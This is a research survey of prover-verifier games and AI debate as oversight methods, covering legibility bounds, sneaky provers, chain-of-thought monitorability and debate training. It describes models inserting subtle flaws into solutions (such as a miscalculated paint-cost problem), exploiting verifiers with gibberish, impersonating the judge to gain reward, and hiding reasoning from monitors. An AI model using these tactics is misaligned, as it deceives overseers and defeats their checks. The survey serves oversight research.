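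Without an adversary, the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur can cheat by using a code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin can show sea whenever the picture contains a boat and sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur learns the code and is always right, although neither feature helps distinguish the classes. A second prover, Morgana, tries to make Arthur name the wrong class, and he does not know which prover he is dealing with. She can exploit the code by showing him the sky in a picture of a boat, so that he answers "island". Arthur is allowed to answer "don't know", so he starts giving that answer to ambiguous features, and Merlin has to switch to informative ones.

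Completeness here means that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's feature, and soundness means that Morgana does not get him to name the wrong one. Wäldchen and colleagues want to use the two error rates to infer how informative Merlin's features are. They measure informativeness by precision, the average probability that another image containing the same feature belongs to the same class. High precision implies high mutual information between feature and class.

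Their first theorem assumes a perfect Morgana. If Arthur fails on at most a share ε of images, either because Merlin cannot convince him or Morgana fools him, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the images. Arthur does not have to be the best possible classifier, because a worse one only makes ε larger.

The second theorem allows all three players to be imperfect. For completeness error ε_c and soundness error ε_s,

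precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. Among images that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully, the relative success rate α compares how often Morgana convinces Arthur of the wrong class with how often Merlin convinces him of the right one. The quantity κ measures a property of the dataset called asymmetric feature correlation.

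A dataset of fish and fruit images shows why κ is necessary. The first class has six images with a different fish in each and a seventh image with six different fruits. The second class has six images with one of those fruits in each and a seventh with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears exactly once in each class, so no single feature is informative, and the precision is 50%. But Arthur and Merlin can still agree that a fish stands for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two images with six objects, which gives error rates of 1/7. For this dataset κ = 6, and the formula gives a correct lower bound of 36% on precision. Assuming κ = 1 would give a bound of 71%, so uninformative features would be certified as informative.

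The bound is sensitive to κ/α even when the measured errors are small. The following values of the bound assume ε_c = 5%, ε_s = 1% and classes of equal size.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 784 | 6% |

Guessing between two equal classes already gives 50%, so the last two rows guarantee nothing. The last row reflects the only general limit that Wäldchen and colleagues prove for κ, which is the number of features an image can contain. For a cut-out of fixed size from an image of 28 × 28 pixels, that number can be around 784, and it is vastly larger if Merlin may show any set of pixels. They therefore assume that κ and α stay moderate, though they say they cannot currently confirm this for κ. They conjecture that even where a dataset allows such a code, Merlin would have trouble finding it.

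Their experiments support the assumption on simple data. For handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, they could estimate precision directly because many images share the same small feature. The calculated bound always stayed below the estimate, closely for large features and loosely for very small ones. It was also pessimistic when Morgana was an optimiser working directly on the test images and Merlin was a network that had to learn from training images. The bound can be false if the adversary is too weak, whereas an overly strong adversary only weakens it.

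In another test, they trained a classifier on census data to accept only men. Merlin showed it one attribute per person and was penalized for showing sex. When training ignored soundness, Merlin hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. With soundness above 90%, he showed sex again despite the penalty. A much larger penalty made him hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated. The team had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex, and Merlin could have shown them instead to make the decisions look legitimate.

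Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could test commercial classifiers in this way, with an auditor supplying Morgana. The audit is reliable only if the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. A company that used a far stronger model to select features could pass the audit while using a code that the auditor's model fails to discover.

### Which bounds can be computed?

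| Result | What a test can supply | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound equilibrium when the verifier moves first (Anil and colleagues) | nothing directly | a perfect verifier within reach and a prover that finds its best reply |
| Worst-case equilibrium (Hammond and Adam-Day) | errors on sampled claims, which may be too low | the most convincing lie for the hardest claim |
| First Merlin–Arthur theorem | Arthur's failure rate | a perfect Morgana |
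| Second Merlin–Arthur theorem | ε_c, ε_s and B | values for κ and α |
| Attack on a frozen verifier | the false claims accepted under that attack | that later provers are no better at finding lies |

Later work on trained verifiers mostly measures soundness. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the Merlin–Arthur set-up with provers that select concepts, such as an object's parts or properties, instead of pixels. It defines soundness as the rate at which Arthur answers correctly or abstains when Morgana chooses the concepts. An Arthur who always abstained would score 100%, so a high score means little unless completeness is also high.

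A narrower claim can also be tested more completely. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which trains language models to write checkable solutions, requires the verifier to withstand only dishonest provers from the same model family as the model whose answers people will use. That is a reasonable engineering target, but the guarantee must be retested whenever a stronger family replaces the old one.

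Such assumptions are still needed when the verifier asks more questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies language models that question each other over several rounds. As with repetitions of sum-check, more rounds reduce the error only if each round has some chance of exposing any given lie, and a verifier that lacks the relevant knowledge may miss the same lie every time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed, and the verdicts were close to chance.

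A perfect adversary is sometimes computationally feasible. The census data that Wäldchen and colleagues discuss has 14 attributes, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. A computer can try every choice for each person in the test set, so Morgana will find a misleading one if it exists. The guarantee is still statistical for people outside the test set, but it no longer depends on the adversary's skill.

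## What did training against a sneaky prover achieve?

Anil and colleagues tested their game on hidden bits and small images. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models solving grade-school math word problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a large model for writing wrong solutions that a small verifier accepted, then trained the next verifier to reject them. They wanted to make the large model's correct solutions more legible, meaning that a reader can easily tell from the text whether a solution is right. The models, from the GPT-4 family, are long out of date, but later work still builds on the method.

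### One prover with two roles

The prover is a single network that receives a problem and a prompt assigning it a helpful or sneaky role. In both roles it should convince the verifier, using a correct solution when helpful and an incorrect one when sneaky. The sneaky prompt includes instructions to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. If h(x) and s(x) are the helpful and sneaky solutions, the verifier's loss is

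½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where E is the average over problems, and ℓ(v, c) is zero when v = c and positive otherwise. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score v and on whether the solution fits the role (q = 1) or not (q = 0). Correct solutions fit the helpful role, and incorrect ones fit the sneaky role. The theory requires two conditions:

1. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not.
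2. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Theorem 1 assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Then the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. Here, complete means that the helpful prover is always right and always gets the top score, and sound means that every wrong solution gets a score of 0, whoever writes it.

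The proof of soundness relies on the fact that a verifier that moves first has zero loss at equilibrium, as in Anil and colleagues' game. The verifier therefore gives a score of 0 to any wrong solution that the sneaky prover writes. If some other wrong solution had a higher score, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it, and the players would not be in equilibrium.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between this theorem and their experiment. First, language models choose their words partly at random and can compute only some of the functions that the theorem allows. Second, nothing guarantees that training neural networks will find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, so the team hoped for an approximate, local one. The theorem also shares Anil and colleagues' assumption that a perfect verifier is attainable.

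### From the theorem to a training run

The team added 100,000 ChatGPT-generated problems to a public set, then used half of the total to train the prover and half to train the verifier. In each round, they first trained a new verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a new prover against that verifier with reinforcement learning. Both networks restarted from the same initial weights each round, so only the solutions carried over, including those that had fooled earlier verifiers.

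In practice, the verifier learned to compare two solutions z₁ and z₂ to the same problem. Its score V could be any number, and its loss was

−E[log σ((V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) · sign(c(x, z₁) − c(x, z₂)))] + λE[V(x, z)²],

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the first term is about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 2.13. The second term keeps the scores close to zero. (The published formula lacks the first minus sign, an evident slip, since without it the verifier would learn to prefer wrong solutions.)

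An obvious reward for the prover is the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role, and −2 otherwise. This satisfies both conditions as long as no score falls below −2, but training with it went badly. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The team suspects that the verifier could therefore rely on style instead of learning to check the mathematics.

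Another reward worked better. It first subtracts from each solution's score the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. If the result, V′, is above zero, the solution earns V′ if it fits the role and −V′ if it does not. Every other solution earns −1. With this reward, the small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

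This reward gave the best results, but the theorem does not cover it because it breaks the first condition. In the helpful role, a wrong solution half a point above average earns −0.5, while a correct solution below average earns −1. The team put persuasion ahead of correctness here because it helped training converge.

### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same kind of prover, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose substantially, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

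To measure legibility, the team had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper, and they saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each prover. The team removed four contractors who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. The study left out problems for which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round.

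OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from correctness-only training as when judging less optimised ones. In the game, however, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them as accurately as those of the initial model, which had just learned from human-written mathematics. The game therefore preserved the model's initial legibility while making it considerably better at solving problems.

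*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, reports that the game reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for correctness-only training. This difference is called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. Combined with Kim and Lee's figures, this implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

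The tax may be smaller than 20 points. The team could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though it knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The 45-second limit also penalises length, because a reader who gets through only half of a long solution has to guess, even if every sentence is clear. Length is a real problem for someone supervising thousands of answers, but an editor might remove much of it by shortening the solutions.

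### How hard was the verifier to fool?

In practice, Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers from provers that belong to the same model family and have had limited training. They estimated their progress by measuring how much training an attacker needed to fool the verifier.

The attackers were new provers with only the sneaky role, so that they did not share weights with a helpful prover. Two used the rewards described above, and counted as successful when 95% of their answers were wrong and those wrong answers were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct solutions. A third maximised the verifier's score, and counted as successful if its accuracy dropped below 20%.

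Over five rounds of the game, the attacks needed more and more steps to find exploits. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute, all three attacks failed to find an exploit within 8,000 steps from the second round on. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three kept finding exploits until round 4. In another test, the verifier picked the best of many solutions, half of them correct, and it chose a correct one more often in later rounds.

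These tests compare verifiers and attackers, but they do not measure the share of wrong solutions that a verifier would accept at a fixed score. They also do not cover an attacker with 80,000 steps instead of 8,000. The authors call their attacks "far from complete" and see no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* measures how often a verifier accepts a wrong answer from a dishonest prover, using newer models with no special training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question for up to 12 rounds, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was smaller and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted it in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference that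 could be due to chance. According to the paper, these rates cover two particular strategies and are not a bound for provers that adapt.

Provers that learn from a verifier's scores can learn to fool it with tricks simpler than a clever argument. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a trained mathematics verifier became easier to exploit during reinforcement learning, as the model being trained learned to pass with empty symbols or gibberish.

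### The size of the gap

The game worked only when the verifier was neither too small nor too large.

| Verifier's training compute, as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | More robust verifiers and legible provers |
| Equal | Strong provers, poor legibility, no gain in robustness |

With the smallest verifier, a prover answered a problem about three people's ages by repeating phrases about "useful notations" and concluding that somebody had paid 385 dollars. The team suspects that such a verifier is too weak to check anything, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They could not rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

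This matters because the small verifier stood in for people, and nobody knows where a person would fall on this scale relative to a much more capable model. If the right size of verifier grows with the prover, the verifier may eventually accept arguments that people cannot follow. The experiment does not show whether this would happen, because it varied only the verifier and used problems that the contractors could have solved themselves.

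Training the verifier also required known answers. A program labelled each solution by its final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancelled out counted as correct. Tasks where nobody knows the answer, which are where people most need help, have no such labels. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to these tasks, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

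### Training a better liar

The sneaky prover's early mistakes were easy to see. In a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after 60% are sold, a solution from round 1 included the speculation that "women who sell lemonade often have lots of family members". By round 3, the flaws were much smaller. One problem was to work out what Tom and Jerry would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, if a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The prover added up the areas correctly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons and charged each of them $100. The quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75.

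GPT-4 rated each part of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the training rounds while the lowest stayed very low, so most of each solution had become sound, but a strong reader could still find the bad step.

The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. That finding comes from a pilot study of ten contractors that the authors call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain why they did worse on the later ones. Their accuracy was also comparatively high even then. It is plausible that the sneaky prover learned to fool people, not only the verifier, and the paint problem shows how it might, but the main study of 75 contractors did not test this.

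Releasing the helpful prover is dangerous whatever the exact size of the effect, because the same network becomes the sneaky prover when given a different prompt. A developer could avoid this by using a separate network for the sneaky role and keeping it private, as the team did for its attacks. Because the sneaky prover is prompted and rewarded to lie, it provides little evidence about a model that deceives without being told to.

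Kirchner and colleagues suggest using sneaky provers to train critics, models that point out flaws. *SPC* (2025) describes such a method for single steps. A "sneaky generator", based on a 7-billion-parameter model, replaces one step of a correct solution with a flawed version, and a critic learns to tell flawed steps from good ones.

The generator's replacement might be correct, so another model completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The pair goes into the game only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the replacement never does. This requires a known final answer, but people don't have to label the steps. The filter also discards errors from which a solver sometimes recovers, so the critic gets little practice on those.

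### Can a translator avoid the tax?

In the 2024 game, the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. The team thought this might have limited the prover's accuracy, and proposed having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tested this in 2026 by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator in a helpful and a sneaky role. The helpful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky one was given the right answer and had to argue for a different one.

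| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. Relative to correctness-only training, the ordinary game did far worse in Kim and Lee's experiments than in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee used small models, ran the ordinary game for fewer rounds and had to change several details of the method. They also note that the prover in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the loss.

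A translation must be legible as well as keep the original answer, but the study did not test legibility with people. One example gives reason to doubt that the translations were legible. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the helpful translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator presents the same two steps and answers 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice the missing step and do the sum.

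Separating the two jobs also creates a problem when the solver is wrong. The helpful translator must then defend a wrong answer, and only the verifier can keep that answer from being accepted. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the helpful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one.

### A clear solution and a true account

A solution is legible if it lets a reader check whether the answer is right, and faithful if it also shows how the model reached that answer. Legibility may be enough for a mathematics problem, because a valid derivation proves its conclusion however the model found it. It is not enough when people want to know the model's reasons. For example, a purchasing system might choose a supplier for a hidden reason, then write a clear and correct price comparison that happens to favour the same supplier.

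(Kim and Lee call their helpful translator "faithful", but they mean only that it keeps the solver's final answer. Its reward does not depend on whether it describes the solver's reasoning.)

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, exposed the difference by separately asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. A reader who sees only one of these arguments may find nothing odd about it.

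*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Reasoning in a language the reader does not know can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Training a model to write for a verifier targets legibility but does not directly reward coverage.

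Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how training only for correct answers affects whether a model uses its written reasoning and whether that reasoning is clear. To test use, they cut the reasoning off at each point and made the model answer immediately. If the probability of its answer hardly changes, the reasoning made little difference. To test clarity, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as clear if that model gives the same answer both times.

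When a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 40 tasks, the influence of its reasoning on the answer fell in 19 of them, and the clarity of the reasoning fell in 17. For tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar accuracy, so the written steps had contributed little to accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. The first, tested on eight of the worst tasks, was to have the model imitate worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the clarity score reached about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with less than 0.1 without them. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. No legibility tax appeared in these experiments.

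However, their clarity test has no sneaky prover. A plain argument for a wrong answer passes as easily as one for a right answer, because the test checks only whether the text points to a single conclusion. These models have therefore learned to write clearly, but nobody has trained a verifier to catch their clear arguments for wrong answers.

Kirchner and colleagues warned that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions, which was another argument for a separate translator. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, suggests that leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to prevent this. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Innocent-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, because the output follows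 from the reasoning, so training reinforces both. Kim and Lee's solver should avoid these effects during the game, because its weights are frozen and only the translator learns.

### How readable are reasoning models now?

Results are mixed on whether newer models' reasoning becomes unreadable when they are rewarded only for right answers, as in the baseline of the 2024 experiment. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent final answer, while Anthropic's Claude models were more legible.

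The illegible parts of a model's reasoning seemed useful, since accuracy dropped heavily when the model had only the legible parts. But according to Jose's summary of the paper, illegibility had no real correlation with performance across many responses to the same question. A model may come to depend on illegible text that doesn't improve its performance.

The result for R1 also depended on which company hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports rerunning the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the apparent effect of training may therefore come from how a company serves the model. Training probably still explains part of it, because *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*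 reports small training runs, especially ones with more random sampling, that led to high accuracy alongside nonsensical reasoning.

Even fluent reasoning may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the beginning of a larger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. The study used about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but ranked 11th in how often small models could finish from its reasoning.

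More accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful to weaker ones (a rank correlation of −0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions, tying for third place in accuracy at 70% but ranking first and third in helpfulness.

On mathematics problems, small models were also better at recognising wrong solutions from models that ranked high on this measure. Their F1 score, which combines the share of wrong solutions they caught with the share of flagged solutions that were in fact wrong, was 0.80 for Kimi's natural mistakes and 0.47 for those of GPT-OSS-120B. The score was 0.83 when a larger model had inserted errors into GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so a test with planted errors would have greatly overstated how well small models catch that model's natural mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, the link between ranking and error detection disappeared once Roytburg and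 colleagues controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

Developers now rely on readable reasoning as one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists monitoring of an agent's reasoning alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review. The company considers models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning reassuring because it should make it harder for them to hide something there. The finding applies to present models, and further training might change it. It also does not cover the solution that the user sees, which the sneaky prover learned to control quite well. Outsiders have little chance to check such reports for leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers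 release only summaries of the reasoning.

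## Do trained models find the strategies the theorems rely on?

The debate theorems show that an honest strategy exists and does well. A model in training starts with a different strategy and changes it in small steps, towards whatever has just earned more reward. Whether those steps lead to honest play depends partly on the kind of equilibrium the theorem describes and partly on how well the other player plays during training.

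### What each equilibrium asks of training

A model can learn a dominant strategy from any opponent against which no other strategy does equally well, and it doesn't have to start again when the opponent changes. In the sensitivity-based protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice wins every run, whatever Bob does. But if a badly trained Bob always picks the same subclaim, an Alice who puts her errors in other subclaims also wins every run, so her reward doesn't favor honesty. Training therefore still needs a Bob who samples subclaims roughly as the protocol prescribes. For simple rules such as a majority vote, an ordinary program can compute the probabilities he should use, so he doesn't need training.

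Prover–estimator debate requires more from training because Bob, the follower in its Stackelberg equilibrium, may need to be retrained whenever Alice, the leader, changes. The definition used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires Bob to have a nearly best reply to every strategy Alice might choose, including those she never uses.

Suppose Bob's estimates match Alice's current error rates. If she moves some of her errors to a kind of subclaim he has learned to trust, she gains reward by betting against his estimates there until further training lowers them. She can then move her errors again. Neither move would have increased her reward against a Bob fully retrained on her new errors, but Alice's training responds to her reward against the current Bob. Giving Bob several updates for each of hers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend, shortens the time during which a new kind of lie is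 rewarded.

### Learning a game with too many moves

Learning theory has guarantees for repeated games, but most of the algorithms need time that grows with the number of possible moves. In a debate, a move is a message, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 bits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied what is possible when a player can instead call an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. (This oracle stands for an AI system, not for human judgement.)

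One measure of learning is regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single move, chosen in hindsight, in every round. If both players' regret per round goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Choosing the best reply to past rounds is not enough to achieve this. Suppose Alice hides a flaw in one of two places each round and Bob can check one of them. If he always checks the place where the flaw has been more often, and Alice knows this, she hides it in the other place every time. After 1,000 rounds he has caught nothing, although he would have caught about 500 of those flaws by always checking the same place. If he adds random noise to his counts before comparing them, she can no longer predict his choice.

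The same difference appears in the general bounds. With an oracle that returns only exact best replies, the regret of an efficient algorithm can be on the order of √N, where N is the number of moves. With a "smooth" oracle, which adds noise first, it is on the order of

√(T ln N)

after T rounds. For messages of 1,000 bits, √N is about 10¹⁵⁰, while ln N is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. The smooth bound comes from earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The 2023 paper adds an algorithm that achieves a stronger form of low regret at the same time, which matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum.

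These results make debate look learnable in principle, but they assume that the oracle finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model searches near what the model already writes. The guarantee also covers play averaged over all rounds, while developers normally deploy the final model. Finally, the judge's scores determine the equilibrium, so if the judge has a weakness, debaters may achieve low regret by exploiting it well.

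The paper's experiment did not train any model. It had GPT-3.5 debate 100 reading questions. Adding noise to the judge's feedback and to the debaters' choice of words raised accuracy, but the result for the best of three variants was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both players began as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in later ones. Each debate started from the claim that one answer was correct, then followed the main steps of the protocol. Much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the last claim by majority vote over several checks.

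The estimator's penalty for a subclaim was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the estimator's stated probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false. The prover earned rewards for exposing bad estimates and for splits that led to correct answers. Guan and Hou followed the leader–follower order by updating the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth iteration.

Over 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's drift from the original model, measured by KL divergence, remained almost flat. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator rated everything close to 50%.

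Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They argue that good incentives at equilibrium do not make a game learnable through gradient-based training. Their best evidence is that the larger models showed the same pattern.

Their listed limitations suggest simpler explanations. The models were small by current standards, even the one with 8 billion parameters, and 120 iterations took four days. The debate trees were shallow, and nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent splits. Incoherent splits also made the judges' labels noisy, which both players learned from. In the untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability.

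The training schedule alone may explain much of the result. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in the whole run, and a penalty discouraged each update from moving it away from its starting point. A prover that could tell true subclaims from false ones would easily beat an estimator that assigns 50% to everything, winning about 0.5 on every bet. This prover did not, so training had not yet reached the strategic problem of one player adapting to the other. Because the prover hardly changed, the run gives little evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that agents converge to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

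The results do not contradict the theorem, whose bound on Alice's winnings assumes that Bob's estimates are well fitted. Guan and Hou agree that they have not refuted the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem it was designed to solve. Showing a structural failure would require a well-calibrated estimator and a prover that has changed a great deal and still gains from false claims. Guan and Hou's planned future work would provide much of this. They would first obtain reliable labels for the final claims, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated on new subclaims, then resume joint training, and finally test obfuscation.

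### From selected arguments to trained debaters

Most earlier experiments with language models did not train the debaters. The two best known from 2024 are *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. Both made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping a promising one. Khan's team found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. Kenton's team found more mixed results when debaters and judge had the same information.

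These studies provide little evidence about the theorems. The proofs depend on narrowing the dispute to one small claim that the judge can reliably settle, and the studies' protocols had no rule for doing this. Debaters mostly argued for fixed answers to multiple-choice questions, and the judge read the whole exchange and decided the original question. The closest thing to a small claim the judge could settle was a verified quotation. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that debaters in this line of work could show the judge verified quotes from a story the judge had not read.

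The first clear benefit from training came in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), in which a model trained by debating itself on QuALITY. It had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judge accuracy improved, but the training could not teach the model to choose true answers because it never chose which answer to defend.

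Newer experiments let the first debater propose its own answer and measure whether that answer is right. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) approximated training by sampling many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and keeping those that a weaker judge preferred. On programming problems, stronger selection produced solutions that the judge rated more favourably but that were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's best attempts as well made no measurable difference, but the main experiment covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small one.

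An untrained critic may not be enough once the first debater is trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The same network, with different prompts, played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. A weaker model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. Neither reward used the correct answers.

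| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas accuracy without a critic fell as Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of her solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or Bob. In practice nobody would have the correct answers, so nobody would know to stop training before accuracy fell. The accuracy figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their calculation overstates the certainty that debate is better.

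In their preliminary tests, debates with an untrained critic did no better than training without one, which seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result. Training Alice's weights can teach her a trick that works on all questions, which choosing among her samples for one question cannot do. A fixed critic may therefore cope when Alice's answers are chosen from samples but fail when her weights are trained. This would fit the theory, in which a follower needs refitting as the leader changes, but the two experiments also differ in models and tasks.

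### Did the debaters reach an equilibrium?

Kenton and colleagues looked for signs that training had settled by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and each Bob with earlier and later Alices. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training and Bob after about 25%, with no obvious cycling between strategies. This is encouraging, because the win rate could be stable even if both players kept changing strategy. However, the opponents in this test were similar to those each player had trained against. A stricter test would freeze the final Alice and train a new Bob against her until he stopped improving.

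Training with debate also brought Alice to about the same peak accuracy even when she started with a prompt telling her to give wrong answers. A harder test would use a model that avoids rewarded behaviour to protect its aims, which the prompt did not make Alice do.

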